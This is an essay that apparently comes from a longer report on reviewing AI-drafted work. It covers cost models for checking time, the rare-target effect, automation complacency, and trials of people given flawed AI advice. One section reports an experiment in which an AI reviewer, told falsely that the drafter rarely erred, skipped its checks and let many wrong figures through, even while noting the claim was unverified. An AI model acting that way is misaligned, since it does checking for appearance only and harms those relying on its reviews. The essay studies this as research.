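Deming assumes each check has a fixed cost, but a reviewer can spend two minutes on a draft or twenty. Lijo works out how long is worthwhile. In his model, a draft contains an error with probability q. The reviewer decides in advance to check for V minutes, and the catch rate is again 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average search time. Repairing an error takes R minutes. An error that the reviewer misses takes c minutes to deal with later, often somebody else's.

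Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q × e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds a remaining error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when

q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

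V = κ × ln(q / q*), where q* = κ / (c − R)

Here q* is the break-even error rate. If q is below q*, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so the reviewer should not check at all.

Lijo's example has κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 minutes and c = 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per draft |
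|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column hardly changes. If a firm replaces an AI system that errs in 10% of drafts with one that errs in 1%, and its reviewers respond sensibly, they save eleven and a half minutes a draft but let through the same number of errors. This is because a sensible reviewer stops when the remaining risk has fallen to q*, which depends only on how hard errors are to find and how much they cost. A better system's drafts start closer to q*, so they need less checking. Fewer errors get through only when the system's error rate falls below q*, where reviewers stop checking altogether.

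A firm that wants fewer escaped errors therefore gains more from making errors easier to find. If links to sources or automatic tests halved the average search time to 2.5 minutes, the break-even rate would halve to 0.42%, and the rate of escaped errors would also halve.

To justify not checking, the firm has to show that the error rate is below q*. In Lijo's example, the rule of three requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors. If the auditors catch only 60% of errors, the number rises to 588. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, low enough to use unchecked, would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only 17% of the time.

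Under this model, the firm in the payments example should check each payment more deeply than it does now. If a $20 check catches 60% of errors and the catch rate follows Lijo's curve, the firm should spend about $35 on each payment and catch 80%. Its total monthly cost would fall from $639,000 to about $571,000. Without the severe error, the best amount to spend is zero, as under Deming's rule. The calculation assumes that a severe error takes as long to find as any other. A misplaced decimal point may be easier to spot, and a payment to a sanctioned company may be much harder.

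### Misplaced trust

All of this assumes that reviewers know the error rate. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but a reviewer believes only 1% do. With Lijo's figures, the reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of all drafts get through with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors take an average of 45 minutes per draft to fix, a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

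A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake and thinks the error rate is ten times its true value spends an extra 11.5 minutes checking. Catching more errors recovers some of that time, so the net loss is only 7 minutes. In general, a reviewer who divides the true error rate by m loses κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes, as long as the believed rate is still above q*. The loss from underestimating the error rate grows almost in proportion to the factor of the underestimate, while the loss from overestimating it grows only with the logarithm of the factor. Someone unsure how good an AI system is therefore loses less time by erring toward too much checking.

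### How much depends on the shape of the curve

Lijo shows that, whatever the relation between checking time and catch rate, people who believe errors are rarer check no more, and usually less, and let through at least as many errors. His exact formulas depend more on the exponential curve he assumed. When he replaced it with two others, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. Over-trust still didn't improve the work in any of his 12 comparisons.

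The formulas also change if a reviewer stops at the first error instead of checking for a fixed time. With Lijo's figures, escaped errors are then 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so a better AI system leads to slightly more escaped errors.

The shape of the curve also affects how a firm should spread a small budget. On the exponential curve, a check is most productive in its first moments, so a firm with $10,000 would catch 4.5% of errors with a $1 glance at every payment, but only 3% with $20 checks on 5% of payments. Real invoices probably don't work this way, because a reviewer has to open the file and find the contract before they can spot an error, and a $1 glance may be over by then. If checks have this kind of start-up time, a few thorough checks are better than many quick ones.

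### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers in 540 sessions. Each draft was a brief with nine figures taken from three companies' accounts, and either all the figures were right or one was a planted error. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of the accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes by that count, so the break-even error rate was 27/600, or 4.5% of drafts.

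When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. He takes this as support for diminishing returns. The first lookup clearly helped most, but later ones added a fairly steady 8 to 9 percentage points each on average, and each setting had only 25 faulty drafts.

He then told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. In 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5% it checked every line in just over half of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. This all-or-nothing pattern is closer to Deming's rule than to the gradual adjustment in Lijo's own model. However, he estimates that at 5% a single lookup would have saved about four minutes a draft compared with either extreme.

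The clearest result is that the reviewer checked too little when it was told that the drafter rarely made errors. Lijo gave it 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When he told it the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. By the time estimates in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Warning it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the whole effect came from checking less.

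The experiment tested one model that was following costs given in its instructions, so it is evidence about AI review pipelines, not about people. The experiment couldn't test the prediction that escaped errors stay level as AI systems improve, because nine lookups always found the error. It also doesn't show what happens when errors are rare, because the drafts in the 2% and 5% conditions had only one error in total.

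### Reviewer time

Cost models assume a firm can buy as many checks as it wants. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $60, a $20 check takes 20 minutes. The example firm's 500 monthly checks then take 167 hours, or about one full-time job. Checking every payment would take about 21 people with $20 checks, and about 37 with the $35 checks that minimise expected cost.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as an inequality:

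number of items × review time per item ≤ reviewer time available

When an organisation exceeds it, either coverage or review depth has to fall, and more errors escape. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application. After promotion they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Adding reviewers may help only temporarily. If the work to be reviewed grows by a fixed percentage each year and the number of reviewers does not, the work will eventually exceed the time available. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps far more. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work people may submit and capping reviewers' hours, with unfinished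 work carried over. Overload then creates a visible queue instead of making reviews more superficial, which managers can't see.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and has in mind patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A firm decides how much work to delegate to AI, so it can refuse to delegate more than it can review. But if its reviewers are already fully occupied, a check costs whatever the same 20 minutes would have saved on another item, which can be much more than $20.

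### When the person who checks does not bear the loss

A check on a payment saves the example firm $66 on average, but a reviewer who would bear 1% of the loss from a missed error gains only 66 cents from the same 20 minutes of effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers in this position, who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Each worker chooses the option that is best for them, and the employer has to accept the outcome.

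In the basic model, the benefit of delegation is proportional to the share of work delegated, so workers delegate either everything or nothing, and a tiny change in their skill or in the AI system can make them switch. If delegation becomes more burdensome as workers delegate more, they switch gradually, but their choices still conflict with the employer's interests.

A better AI system can therefore make the work worse. In Huang and colleagues' example, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI system at 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Suppose the worker is poor at checking but quick at the job, so that doing a task by hand takes only 1 unit of effort. Delegating would save that 1 unit but lose 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI system improves to 70%, delegating loses only 14 × 0.05 = 0.7, so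 the worker delegates every task without checking. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%. The employer loses 26 × 0.05 = 1.3 units and gets back 0.3, because it counts 30% of the worker's saved effort as its own gain.

Nobody in this example is lazy or mistaken about the AI system. When Huang and colleagues add workers who overestimate the system or have too little time to do the work by hand, results get worse for a wider range of workers. Employers can narrow the gap by paying people to check.

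The model is theoretical, but Huang and colleagues show how to fit it to data on clinicians who read chest X-rays. In their example, one clinician working alone matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and matched them in 15. The AI system alone matched them in 14. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only 9% of the system's errors. The pattern fits the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

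### Losses a firm cannot survive

An expected-cost rule treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $100. That is reasonable for a firm that can absorb the $1 million loss whenever it comes. Lijo's model rests on the same assumption.

Now suppose that the severe error costs $100 million and happens once in a million payments. The expected loss per payment is still $100, so the firm should still spend $35 on each check. But at 10,000 payments a month, the firm makes 1.2 million payments in ten years. The chance that at least one such error escapes in that time is 70% with no checks, and still 21% with a $35 check on every payment. If the firm has $20 million in capital, the first escaped error will bankrupt it, however low its average costs were until then.

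The rule can even lead such a firm to check less. The firm can't lose more than the $20 million it has, so if it counts only its own losses, the severe error costs it an average of $20 per payment instead of $100. A $20 check then saves it only about $18, so under the rule it should check nothing. Customers, creditors or the public bear the other $80 million of the loss.

A firm can instead cap the probability of ruin and look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Checks alone may be a poor way to do this. On Lijo's curve, reducing the ten-year risk to 1% would take $104 of checking per payment, or more than $1 million a month, about as much as the firm expects to lose with no checks. If the ruinous error is an oversized payment, a bank limit that blocks any transfer above a set amount reduces the risk as much for almost no cost.

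For severe harm, the number of errors matters as well as the rate. Naito points out that if volume grows faster than the error rate falls, failures increase. If the example firm's AI system halved its error rate and the firm tripled the number of payments, severe errors would rise from two to three every two months.

Some losses also have no agreed price. Deming thought no one could put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the resulting lost business. He suspected that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949 if they had relied on cost-benefit analysis. In the payments example, full checking pays if a severe error costs more than about $235,000. A firm may be confident that a severe error would cost more than that even if it can't say how much.

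## Laboratory studies of attention when errors are rare

The cost models assumed that the catch rate depends only on how much reviewer time a firm pays for. In the example, a $20 check catches 60% of errors whether the AI system gets 5% of payments wrong or 0.05%. Psychologists have reason to doubt that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. Long before anyone reviewed AI output, they ran experiments in which people searched images for targets that seldom appeared or monitored machines that seldom failed.

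### Rare targets in images

Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention, and colleagues gave people a simulated airport baggage screening task. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches for a letter T among Ls, for hazards on the road and for cancers in mammograms. Professional training doesn't remove it, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that radiologists and transportation security officers show it too.

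Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the caseload of a city hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half had cancer, and missed a much smaller share of the cancers. The images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, put the miss rate in the clinic at up to 30%. They also quote a miss rate of up to 95% for airport baggage screeners, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of rarity from other causes of missed weapons.

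### A stricter criterion for saying "found"

People can miss more targets without getting worse at recognising them. Psychologists distinguish between sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying "found".

Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each payment is, on an internal scale where sound payments average 0 and faulty ones 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who flags everything above 1 misses 7% of the faulty payments and wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones. If the same reviewer flags only payments above 2, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 2%. Wolfe and colleagues saw about the same rise in misses, with no change in sensitivity.

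A stricter criterion can even be sensible. In the example firm's monthly sample of 500 payments, it would miss an extra 0.6 errors on average and avoid about 68 false alarms. If all errors were ordinary ones that cost $2,000, it would save money whenever a false alarm costs more than about $18 to investigate. But the severe error raises the average cost of an error to about $22,000, so the stricter criterion saves money only if each false alarm costs nearly $200 or more.

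*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether criterion or sensitivity changes. In each comparison, targets appeared in 1–30% of trials in one condition and in 40–60% in the other. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity did not reliably change. The data did not show a smaller shift for professionals than for novices.

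The shift was about one standard deviation larger when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who hears "correct" after hundreds of "nothing here" answers soon learns how rare targets are. Feedback at the end of each block of trials made no clear difference, but all six estimates for it came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and people counted more borderline cases as belonging to a category as it became rarer. A reviewer of nearly perfect drafts might similarly start sending them back over trivial faults.

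Most people who review AI work learn of a missed error weeks later, if at all, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. Publication bias may also have inflated the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. But the radiologists in the hospital study got no verdict after each image in their daily work either, and they still missed far more cancers when cancer was rare.

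### Stopping early and mind wandering

A second explanation, supported by eye-tracking studies, is that people stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a T among 24 letter-like shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays in one block and 50% in another. Each student's score was their hit rate minus their false alarm rate. The average score was 56% when targets were common and 40% when they were rare. Students who searched longer before giving up tended to do much better in the rare-target block (a correlation of 0.79), as did those who scored well when targets were common (0.67). In an earlier experiment with 40 people that Peltier and Becker describe, three found none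 of the rare targets and eight found all of them. A firm that applies one catch rate to its whole review team may therefore badly misjudge individual reviewers.

However, Kunar and colleagues note that deliberately slowing people's responses in experiments has done little to reduce the low prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses in moving displays to how much evidence people need before they report a target, rather than to ending the search too early.

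Kunar and colleagues' own work also shows that the criterion moves easily. They showed untrained participants 500 mammograms, 20 of them with a cancer, and told one group after each block that it was missing about 40% of the cancers, whatever its real performance. This group missed fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback, but it also raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with a cancer from those without.

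Some misses may happen because people get used to pressing the key for "absent" and press it by mistake. In one experiment the prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, but Peltier and Becker report that other researchers could not replicate this.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested a newer explanation. Sixty people each searched 1,420 online displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 of them and in half of displays for the other 33. After one in four displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They got no feedback on their search answers, so learning of a mistake couldn't prompt them to report that their mind had wandered.

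People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the increase was larger in the rare-target group. A statistical model that used only mind wandering predicted misses at least as well as models that also included how common the targets were. Dewis and colleagues nevertheless draw a weaker conclusion than their title suggests. They conclude that rare targets make minds wander, that wandering causes misses, and that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

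Mind wandering may not have caused the misses. The experimenters didn't make anyone's mind wander, so tiredness or boredom could have caused both. In displays without a target, which made up nine-tenths of the rare-target group's work, that group did not clearly report more mind wandering than the other group. People also answered "absent" faster when targets were rare, but slower when their minds had wandered, so wandering can't explain why people stop searching early.

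If mind wandering matters, the time a reviewer spends on a payment is an unreliable guide to how carefully they checked it. A reviewer may have the invoice open for 20 minutes and spend ten of them thinking about something else.

### Watching over a reliable machine

People in a search experiment have to look at every image, but someone supervising an automated system can leave it alone and do something else. Because the system usually works, they may monitor it less than its failures warrant, which is called automation complacency.

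*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine caught either stayed constant, at a low or high level, or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant.

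This experiment mainly shows an effect of constancy. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, examined the effect of reliability more directly in two studies where people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring an automated system.

Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), which Scerbo supervised, reports two experiments. In one, participants had only a single automation failure to detect over three sessions. Participants monitored poorly when the system was as reliable as real equipment, and they got worse as they gained experience with it. They trusted the system more when it was more reliable, and those who trusted it more monitored it less well. Complex displays made all of these problems worse.

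Trust may also be slow to adjust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust depended on how reliable the system was at the start and did not follow later changes in its reliability. If reviewers behave the same way, a good first month could lead them to trust the AI system too much after an update makes it worse.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, conclude from the literature that complacency may occur only when other tasks compete for attention. Eye-tracking studies show that people who miss automation failures look less at the automated task, and moving its display to the centre of the screen didn't help. Merritt and colleagues add that people may be rational to shift attention to their own tasks when the automation is very reliable. In one study they describe, people caught more failures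 when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

Less reliable automation would not solve this problem, though. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites Wickens and Dixon's finding that people can do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70–75% of the time.

### Complacency, automation bias and fatigue

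These three problems can all lead the example firm to pay a wrong invoice. A complacent reviewer doesn't open the invoice because the last thousand payments were fine. A reviewer with automation bias has the evidence at hand, but accepts the AI system's "matches contract" label instead of comparing the two documents. The third problem is that attention declines with time on a task, so even a reviewer who doesn't trust the AI system at all may miss an error at the end of a long session that they would have caught at the start. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* also distinguishes this decline from complacency, which comes from overestimating what a system can do.

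A firm would need different remedies for fatigue and complacency, because shorter sessions may help a tired reviewer but won't make a complacent one open more invoices.

### Results that don't fit

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) found that people's minds did not wander more when automation was more reliable, although they should if complacency frees attention for other things. Sixteen volunteers supervised a simulated drone's autopilot on two separate days. The autopilot steered toward a collision in 40% of 67 encounters with obstacles on one day and in 7% on the other. The volunteers trusted the more reliable autopilot more. Mind wandering did increase with time, as thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

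The volunteers caught 87% of the unreliable autopilot's 27 errors and 92% of the reliable one's five. (The article reports these rates the other way round, but its average of 23.4 errors caught is possible only where there were 27.) They did not miss a larger share when errors were rarer, but this is weak evidence against complacency. Each person saw only five errors on the reliable day, an orange circle on the screen marked each impending collision, and the experimenters had not set out to study performance.

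Experienced staff may also behave differently from volunteers. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 British railway signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes each. An automated system set the routes for trains, and the signallers, who had all used it for at least five years, could step in whenever they disagreed with it. On average they spent 48% of their time monitoring and 9% intervening, but monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%, even though signallers at the same workstation faced nearly identical traffic. Nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

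Trust had no detectable relation to how much the signallers monitored, but it was related to how often they intervened. The strongest link was that signallers who intervened less were more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also rated it as more reliable on one of the questions. A few of these links may be chance, because the comparison had 19 signallers and tested 19 statements against each of three activities. The system was also highly reliable throughout, so the study can't show what signallers would do if its reliability changed. But it does suggest that knowing where a system tends to fail can guide people's checking, and a firm can teach its reviewers where those failures tend to occur.

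### A lower catch rate can still mean fewer escaped errors

Better AI systems can still be worth using when people catch a smaller share of the errors, because there are fewer errors to miss. Under Wolfe and colleagues' conditions, 10,000 images would contain 5,000 targets when targets are common, and people would miss 350 of them. When targets are rare, the same number of images would contain 100 targets, and people would miss 30.

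Suppose the example firm checks every payment and its AI system becomes ten times as reliable, so that 5 payments in 10,000 are faulty instead of 50, but its reviewers' catch rate halves from 60% to 30%. The number of errors that escape still falls from 20 a month to 3.5. It would have fallen to 2 if the reviewers had stayed as attentive as before, so their lost attention lets through 1.5 more errors a month, far fewer than the better system prevents.

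Even if the reviewers stopped looking altogether, only 5 errors would escape each month. The result changes only if the reviewers were excellent to begin with. If they caught 95% of errors before the change, 2.5 escaped each month. Afterward they would catch 47.5% of 5 errors and miss about 2.6, so the tenfold improvement in the AI system would not reduce the number that escape.

Severe errors can also reverse the result. The improvement may come from a developer fixing ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to notice, while severe ones stay as frequent as before.

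| With every payment checked | Before | All errors ten times rarer | Only ordinary errors ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors a month | 49 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Severe errors a month | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Escaped errors a month | 20 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Monthly loss from escaped errors | $439,200 | $76,860 | $706,860 |

In the last column, about four-fifths fewer errors escape, but the loss rises by 61% because reviewers who have come to expect clean payments now miss 70% of the severe errors. The higher miss rate matters less if the firm checks only 5% of its payments, because its reviewers were stopping very few severe errors anyway.

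A falling catch rate also makes the firm underestimate its error rate. If the error rate falls tenfold, to 0.05%, and the catch rate halves from 60% to 30%, a firm that still assumes a 60% catch rate will conclude that the error rate has fallen twentyfold, to 0.025%.

### From images and control panels to reports and code

Participants in these experiments did not read reports or code. However, the two mechanisms with the best support, a stricter criterion and stopping early, involve decisions more than eyesight, so they could well affect readers too. Someone reviewing a contract summary also has to decide how suspicious a sentence must look before they check it against the contract, and when to stop reading.

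But the size of the effect could be quite different. Anyone who looks straight at a T can recognize it, whereas a wrong figure in a report looks just like a right one until somebody compares it with the source. Readers may therefore miss many errors even when errors are common, which would leave less room for rarity to lower the catch rate.

Reviewers also seldom know exactly what they are looking for. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything that belonged to a broader category. When category targets made up only a fifth of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. When both kinds were equally common, people missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. "Anything wrong with this code" is a very broad category, which is a reason to expect general reading to work less well than a search for named faults,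 such as a changed bank account.

Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2–5% of trials, and none went below 1%, whereas the example firm's error rate is 0.5%. Breast screening is closer to that rate, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so the hospital study is probably the best guide to how such rarity affects trained people. Radiologists and readers of reports also have an advantage over people in many older attention experiments, because an image or document stays in view until they move on, while the signal in those experiments appeared only briefly.

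The automation experiments apply most directly to people who supervise an AI system while doing other work, such as a programmer who approves an agent's commands between meetings. A reviewer with no other task is more like the participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' monitoring-only condition, who did well. But their performance over a laboratory session may not hold up over years of review work.

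If the example firm measures the 60% by testing reviewers on a batch in which half of the payments are faulty, the result will probably be too high. People who performed like those in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment would score 93% on such a test but catch 70% of errors when only one item in a hundred was faulty. The firm would get a more accurate figure by adding a few known errors to the normal queue over several months, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

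## Trials of people checking AI advice that is sometimes wrong

Searching for a T among Ls or watching an autopilot is very different from reviewing an AI-drafted document, but some newer trials come closer. Researchers gave recruiters, physicians or teachers AI advice on tasks similar to their usual work, and knew which advice was wrong. Most of these trials compare how people perform with right and wrong advice, which shows how much wrong advice can worsen their performance. But to find out whether people check less because an AI system is accurate, researchers have to vary its accuracy.

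### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that measured people's maths skills, so he knew the right answer in every case. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated the accuracy of the recommendations. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged 32 without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20 that depended on their accuracy.

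The table adds his regression estimates to the averages of the group without AI. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI recommendations | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% right | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% right | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

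Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than everyone else. They didn't click on significantly more parts of each application, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already opened. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI didn't speed people up.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker AI did about 0.2 points better on a ten-point score that also counts how confident the recruiters were, a borderline result (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI together may do best with a lower-quality AI. However, a recruiter who had copied the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time, about ten points better than either group with an imperfect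 AI.

Dell'Acqua doesn't report catch rates, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Each decision was a yes or a no, so overruling a wrong recommendation always gave the right answer, and therefore:

errors caught per recommendation = (share correct − share followed + AI error rate) / 2

Recruiters with the 85% AI caught about 7.5 of the 15 errors in every 100 applications, while those with the 75% AI caught about 23.5 of 25. A catch rate above 90% is suspiciously high for people who would be right only 72% of the time without AI, but the gap between the groups is wide. The recruiters with the weaker AI also overruled 31% of its correct recommendations, compared with 22% for the better AI, which is why the two groups made about the same number of correct decisions. The hiring trial counted both kinds of mistake equally. The example firm would care much more about the catch rate, because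 a missed error costs it far more than a false alarm.

Dell'Acqua explains the difference in effort with a model much like the break-even rules for checking. A recruiter can spend effort C (between 0 and ½) to be sure of the right answer. The effort is worthwhile only if, given the AI's signal, the probability that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI system leaves fewer cases in that range, so the recruiter makes the effort less often. This is a response to accuracy that recruiters knew from the start. The gradual loss of vigilance that might follow months of good results is a different effect, which an hour-long task couldn't show.

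### An AI system that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with the help of AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

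This study changes the AI's accuracy over time, so it tests whether people notice a decline. It can't show that the AI's good early performance made people careless, because it has no comparison group whose AI was poor from the start.

The physicians reacted to the decline more than their answers to the questions suggest. In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so they could be right only by rejecting it, which they did at least 58% of the time. In the first block they were right in 81% of cases and the AI was wrong in 10%, so they gave the same right answer as the AI in at least 71% of cases and rejected at most 29% of its answers. A hospital that counted disagreements would have seen them at least double, even though most of its physicians hadn't reported a problem. Neely notes that the study itself points towards monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands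 of decisions.

He also lists its limits: it was a laboratory task that tested one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do.

### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

The other trials with physicians kept the AI's accuracy fixed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In it, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

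Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group graded the answers. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap across all six cases was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, the gap was about 28 points in the three with faulty advice. Using the AI's advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants used it.

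An earlier experiment with radiologists found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

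Telling people the outcome of each decision may not be enough to correct their trust in wrong advice. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians each decided whether to give a made-up drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw immediately whether each patient had recovered, but they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the outcomes. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and physicians failed to realise that too.

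This may be partly because the labels influenced what the physicians saw. A physician who believes a patient is barely sensitive to the drug is less likely to give it, and so sees fewer such patients recover. Reviewers who looked only at payments the AI system marked as doubtful would similarly miss any errors in the payments it had not marked.

### Automation bias or ordinary bad information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician may well do worse after reading a confident wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter, and nobody would call that automation bias. A lower diagnostic score can't show whether the physicians in Pakistan deferred to the AI or studied the evidence and found its wrong answer persuasive.

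Researchers could settle the dispute by giving another group of physicians the same wrong advice but attributing it to a senior colleague. If physicians did equally badly with both labels, the problem would be wrong advice from any source, but if they did worse with the ChatGPT label, they would be deferring too much to a machine.

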